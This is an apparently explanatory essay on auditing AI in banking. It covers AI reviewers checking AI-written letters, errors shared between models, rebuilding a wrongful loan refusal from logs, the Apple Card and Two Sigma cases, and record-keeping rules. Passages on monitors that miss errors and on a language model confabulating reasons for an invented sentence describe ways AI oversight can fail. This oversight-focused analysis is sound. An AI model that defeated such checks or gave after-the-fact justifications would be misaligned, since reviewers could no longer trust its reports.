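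Language models can agree well with people on some tasks. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Excluding ties, it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. GPT-4 is now old, but using models to judge answers is still common. These results may not carry over to compliance, where most documents are fine and the reviewer has to find the few that are not.

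Agreement with human reviewers can be a very misleading measure when they object to only a few items. Suppose people read 1,000 letters to customers and object to 50. An AI reviewer that passes all 1,000 agrees with them 95% of the time, but it is useless because it catches none of the bad letters. A second AI reviewer that objects to 50 letters, including 25 of the 50 that people objected to, also agrees with them 95% of the time, yet it catches half the bad letters. A firm should therefore ask how many of the bad letters the system catches and how many good ones it wrongly objects to.

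The writing and reviewing systems may also make the same mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Suppose a bank's system writes 10,000 letters, 500 of them with errors. A reviewing system that misses 10% of those letters lets 50 through, but one that misses 60% because it makes the same mistakes as the writing system lets 300 through.

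Errors that staff plant for a test may not show whether the reviewing system misses the kinds of errors the writing system makes, because people tend to invent obvious mistakes. The bank should also test the reviewing system on errors the writing system actually made, so people have to read enough unfiltered letters to find some. A reviewing model from a different vendor may help, but the two models may have learned from much of the same text.

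The firm is responsible for both the system under review and the system that reviews it. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, said in October 2026 that firms need accountable people who look at the results, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. FINRA's proposal would let firms consider the qualifications and experience of whoever supervises, validates or reviews the AI tool.

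In many firms, the person responsible for the reviewing system will work in compliance. But if compliance staff choose the system, write its instructions and report its results, they cannot assess it independently. Someone else, perhaps internal audit, has to test it, and the head of compliance should be able to say how many errors the system missed in the last test.

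## How is a decision reconstructed after something has gone wrong?

Suppose the bank's letter did list two late payments to a flour supplier in Leeds. Six months after the refusal, the baker complains that she has never bought anything from that supplier, and the bank assigns two investigators. They can find out what data the credit model received, whether a mistake in the data caused the refusal, and who else had the same problem, even though they may never learn why the model weighs debt and late payments as it does.

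### Saving the records

The investigators first stop the bank from deleting anything relevant, including the application, the payment data, the model as it stood on the day of the decision, every draft of the memo and the log of what the loan officer did. They also ask the language model's vendor to keep its logs, which may be deleted sooner than the bank's. They store copies where the people under investigation cannot change them, and record a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. If anyone alters a file, its hash will no longer match the recorded one.

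Anyone reconstructing a decision that involved an AI agent has to stop the agent without destroying the evidence. Revoking its permissions is usually safer than deleting it, because deletion may also erase its working notes. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports a law firm's advice that banks test in advance whether they can suspend an agent, revoke its access and preserve its prompts and activity logs.

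The rest of the investigation depends on what the bank stored when it made the decision. Greenberg Traurig recommends keeping enough to reconstruct important outputs and actions, including inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and changes to the system. For the three kinds of output at the baker's bank, the decision record would need roughly the following:

| | Score | Text | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
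| Version | The trained model and the software that prepares its data | The vendor's exact model version and date | The same for every model and tool it used |
| Inputs | Each value the model received, with its source | The full prompt, and the retrieved documents as they stood that day | Its instructions, and what it read at each step |
| Settings | The limit and any automatic rules | Temperature and maximum length | Permissions and caps on its activity |
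| Output | The unrounded score and the reason codes | The first draft, before anyone edited it | Every tool call, with its time and result |
| People | Any override, and the reason for it | Each edit, and who made it | Who approved, refused or stopped an action |

The language model's first draft is easy to lose. If the officer's edits overwrite it, nobody can tell later whether he or the model wrote that the baker's turnover was volatile.

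In the EU, the AI Act will make some of this compulsory. High-risk systems, which include most AI that scores people for credit, must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs' purposes, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, are to help identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. Article 19, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, one company's unfinished compliance notes, gives the same minimum for firms that use a system. These rules will not apply to credit scoring before December 2027.

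A bank that deleted its logs after six months would lose the baker's logs at about the time she complained. British customers generally have six years to take a complaint to the ombudsman. Article 19 may lead banks to keep logs for longer, since under it financial institutions must keep them with the documentation that financial services law already requires. Even then, a log that shows only that the system ran normally at 10:01 would be little use to the investigators, who need the payment data.

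### Testing the score

The investigators next compare what the model received with the original documents. They need the data from the day of the decision, because the credit bureau may have since corrected its records, and today's file would then not explain the refusal. The stored data show two late payments, which the supplier confirms belong to another bakery with the same postcode and a similar name. The investigators don't yet know whether this error affected the decision.

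The investigators then run the stored model on the stored data. It should return 6.2% again, to as many decimal places as the bank recorded. If it returned 5.7%, something in the record would be wrong or missing. The bank might have saved the wrong version of the model, for example, or changed the software that prepares the data. A match means that the investigators have the right model and data and can start testing changes to them, even if 6.2% was a poor estimate.

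With the late payments removed and everything else the same, the estimate falls to 4.0%, below the 5% limit. The mistake therefore pushed the baker over the limit, and a reviewer can establish this without understanding the model's several hundred decision trees.

Changing only the number of late payments can make this kind of test misleading, because the model may also use facts derived from those payments, such as the number of months since the last one. The model would then be scoring an applicant with contradictory data, such as no late payments but a most recent late payment in March. Investigators should instead correct the original payment record and let the bank's software recalculate the rest. Changing one input at a time can also miss errors that matter only together. Suppose another applicant's estimate is 5.6% and his file contains two mistakes. Correcting one brings the estimate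 to 5.2% and correcting the other brings it to 5.1%, so neither mistake seems to have made a difference to the decision, but correcting both brings it to 4.7%.

The tests can't show how much the late payments and the baker's debt each contributed to her refusal, or that the combination justified such a large effect on the model's output. The bank can correct the mistake without knowing either.

### Why rerunning the memo may fail

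The same approach works less well on the memo. The vendor may have retired the language model. Even if it hasn't, the system changes often and can write different memos from the same file, so an investigator may not be able to reproduce the original. Steptoe notes that the OCC's November 2026 framework treats such variation and changes as reasons why a single validation may not be enough.

If the old version is still available, the investigators can run it many times on the baker's stored file. If, say, 68 of 100 memos mention volatile turnover, the system tends to write this about her. The investigators can then change her accounts to see whether the frequency changes. They still can't be sure what produced the sentence in the memo the officer read.

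Rare errors are harder to reproduce. Suppose the original memo also claimed, falsely, that the baker had missed a rent payment, and none of the 100 new memos repeats the claim. The bank still can't dismiss the error as a one-off, because 100 clean runs show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. At a 3% rate, a bank that writes 40,000 memos a year could make the same kind of mistake 1,200 times a year. The saved draft is the best evidence of what the system wrote.

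The investigators could also ask the language model why it called her turnover volatile. It would probably give a sensible answer about her monthly sales, but it would be writing a likely reply based on the text of the memo and the question. The system doesn't normally keep the calculations that produced the memo, or consult them when asked about it later. The investigators can test the answer by changing the memo to blame weak cash reserves, which the model never mentioned, and asking why it chose that reason. If the model justifies the invented reason just as readily, its answer about turnover is not evidence of why it wrote the original sentence.

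A loan officer may also invent a reason afterwards without realising it. But he was there when the decision was made, he may remember something that no file contains, and he can face consequences for lying. Any reasoning the language model wrote before the memo is better evidence than its later answers because it was written at the time, although it often leaves out things that influenced the model.

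### What the loan officer saw and did

The bank's log might show that the officer opened the memo at 10:02 and signed at 10:04 without opening the accounts. That would be strong evidence that he did not check the turnover himself. A log that shows the accounts open for 20 minutes is weaker evidence that he read them, since he may have left them open while doing something else.

The investigators should interview him before they tell him about the mistaken payments, because people who know how a case turned out tend to remember having had doubts. They can ask what he looked at, whether he considered phoning the baker and what usually happens when he overrules the model. They can also check how he treated similar applicants. If he approved 148 of the last 150 whose estimates were between 3.5% and 4.5%, he would very probably have approved the baker at 4.0%. Nobody can prove what he was thinking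 in those two minutes, but the bank doesn't need to know that to decide her complaint.

### Finding everyone else

The payments ended up in the baker's file because the bank's software matched the credit bureau's records to applicants by name and postcode, and accepted names that were similar but not identical. It will have made the same mistake with other people, most of whom have not complained.

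Suppose the bank searches two years of applications and finds 310 that included someone else's late payments. It corrects the records and reruns the model. For 190 people, the outcome stays the same. Another 74 received a loan but paid a higher rate than they should have. The remaining 46 were refused and would now fall below the limit, but only three of them, including the baker, complained. A bank that dealt only with complaints would miss the other 43 and probably most of the people who overpaid. The bank should also search for the opposite error, because the people who really paid late may have received loans when their records wrongly appeared clean.

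Errors in memos are harder to trace. The bank can search for memos that mention missed rent and compare them with the files, but no simple search will find every memo that left out an important contract. The bank would have to reread a sample of memos, and it might never identify everyone affected.

The OCC's framework covers how banks respond when generative AI or agents go wrong. According to Legal 500, it suggests that after a "misfire" a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independent verify that it has finished putting things right. The framework also covers records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, and procedures to suspend a system or reverse harmful actions, according to National Law Review.

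To put the baker's case right, the bank should correct her record and decide again. It should use her old accounts to decide whether it would have lent to her at the time, because not having the loan may have reduced her sales since then. Whether she can afford a loan now is a separate question. If she borrowed 50,000 elsewhere at 14% when the bank would have charged 9%, she has paid about 1,250 in extra interest over the six months, ignoring repayments. If she couldn't borrow at all and lost a contract to supply a hotel, her loss is larger and harder to prove. Internal audit can check every correction instead of a sample, because there are only 46 refusals to correct.

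### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders replied that his wife had also received much worse terms than he had. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that decided on applications, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. This settled the two complaints but did not establish whether the bank was treating women worse in general.

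The New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes the main test as a regression, which can compare men and women while holding other facts about them constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the Department found no unlawful discrimination, whether intentional or through policies that appeared neutral.

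For each complaint it received, the Department also asked the bank to explain its decision. The bank could always identify the factors involved, such as credit score, income, debt and missed payments. Couples who shared their finances often had quite different credit records. One spouse might be named on the mortgage and hold several cards, while the other had a single card. The Department checked that the bank's reasons were lawful and appeared to fit its policy, and it tested the outcomes. It didn't need to work out how the model combined the factors.

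The size of the dataset makes the result fairly convincing, but outsiders can't check it. The report gives no figures for any remaining gap between men and women and doesn't list the facts the analysts held constant. That list matters because adjusting for a fact can hide the unfairness it causes, as with the college default rates at Earnest. The Department accepted that credit histories can reflect the effects of past discrimination.

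A test of 400,000 applications also can't show that one woman's record was accurate. The report cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study in which 5% of consumers' credit reports contained errors serious enough to make borrowing more expensive.

The Department did criticise customer service and transparency. Goldman Sachs had made cardholders wait six months before they could appeal against their credit limits, but it dropped this rule after the complaints. In June 2020, Goldman Sachs and Apple started a programme that tells some rejected applicants how to qualify. By the time of the March 2021 report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled, and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved for the card.

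### Unauthorised changes at Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses computer models to forecast the prices of shares and other assets. Investment Executive reports that in March 2019 employees pointed out weaknesses in the firm's systems that allowed staff to alter trading models without approval. The firm did not fix the weaknesses until August 2023.

By then, according to the authorities, an employee had taken advantage of them. In September 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Jian Wu, who built models for the firm, with secretly manipulating at least fourteen of his models between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Wu told the firm his models made unique forecasts, but that his changes caused them to copy other models' forecasts.

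Copying harms investors because a firm may reasonably buy more of a share when several independent models predict that it will rise. If five models predict a rise but three of them are really the same model, the firm invests as if it had five independent predictions when it has only three. The SEC alleges that Two Sigma traded in amounts, concentrations and frequencies it had not intended, and that this cost certain clients at least $165 million, which the firm repaid.

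Prosecutors brought criminal charges on the same day. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, puts Wu's inflated pay for the year at about $23 million. Prosecutors allege that he tested the models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, then changed the models' parameters after the firm had approved and released them. They also allege that when the firm discovered the scheme, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones. Wu was a fugitive at the time of the announcement, and these claims remain allegations.

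The SEC had already settled with Two Sigma in January 2025, when the firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC faulted the firm for leaving a known weakness unfixed and failing to supervise an employee. More than two and a half years passed between the employees' warning and the first alleged change.

The important facts were which parameters the firm had approved, which ones were running, who had changed them and what managers knew. Nobody had to explain why a model expected one share to rise and another to fall. Software could compare the approved and running parameters every night without any analysis of what they do. The alleged cover-up also shows why people who can change a model should not be able to edit its log.

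Both of these cases involved predictive models. For generative AI, American supervisors have mostly gathered facts so far. Tolomia (2026) cites a Reuters report that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine bank examination but have not required particular practices.

### When the record is missing

An investigator can reach several kinds of finding without explaining a model, each by comparing two things:

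| Finding | What the investigator compares |
|---|---|
| Breach of process | The approved procedure and what staff did |
| Faulty data | The model's inputs and the original documents |
| Unauthorised change | The approved version and the one in use |
| Harmful pattern | Results for similar people in different groups |

All of these comparisons need records. Suppose the baker's bank overwrites its payment data every month and keeps only the final score. The credit bureau corrected her record in May, so when the investigators rerun the model in July, they get 4.0%. They know that the bank refused her at 6.2% but can't tell whether the cause was the late payments, an older version of the model or a typing error in her debt figure. A better method for explaining models would not help, because the investigators could apply it only to the 4.0% result.

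Without a complete record of the decision, nobody can tell the baker why the bank refused her, even if the model was simple enough to work out by hand. A complete record lets the investigators at least say which changes would have reversed the decision.

### Should a missing record be a breach in itself?

If a regulator can penalise a bank only for harm it can prove, the bank may benefit from keeping poor records. The baker can't create the missing record herself, and she may never learn that it should have existed. This is the best reason to treat a missing record as a breach, whatever else the bank did.

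The Financial Stability Board, an international body, consulted on a menu of twelve practices for AI. Certavixx Technologies, a technology company with an interest in the answer, similarly wanted the Board to name some failings that "cannot be offset by maturity elsewhere", including the lack of an audit trail that nobody can alter. Under that proposal, a bank could not make up for missing logs with good training or an active ethics committee.

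From financial year 2022 until early in financial year 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposed $2.3 billion in penalties on firms that had failed to keep messages their staff sent outside approved systems, for example on personal phones. In a footnote in the *Addendum to Division of Enforcement Press Release* (2026), the SEC's present leadership calls this "an inappropriate use of enforcement resources" that did little to protect investors. A regulator that penalises every missing record may end up pursuing the cases that are easiest to prove, whether or not anyone was harmed.

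Keeping the material needed to reconstruct decisions also costs money, though storage is the smallest part. If each of 40,000 memos a year comes with five megabytes of documents, the total is 200 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Keeping old models working costs more because they may need old software to run, and a vendor may have to be paid to keep a version it would rather retire. Small lenders would find these costs hardest to afford.

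The privacy objection is harder to answer. A bank statement can reveal payments to a clinic, a trade union or a church, and a complete decision record would hold copies of many people's statements for years. Greenberg Traurig notes that the OCC's framework highlights sensitive information in prompts and logs as a risk. A bank can reduce the danger by storing each document once and having the log refer to it, limiting who can open it, and deleting it when the time for complaints has passed. The bank can't keep only hashes instead, because a hash can show that a document is unchanged but can't be used to recover a deleted one.

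It therefore seems reasonable to treat a missing record as a breach when a decision seriously affects someone, such as a loan refusal, but to fine only banks that repeatedly fail to keep records. For a single gap, giving the customer the benefit of the doubt may be enough. If the baker's account was plausible and the bank had lost the data that could disprove it, the ombudsman would assume that the late payments caused the refusal, and the bank would have to compensate her on that basis.
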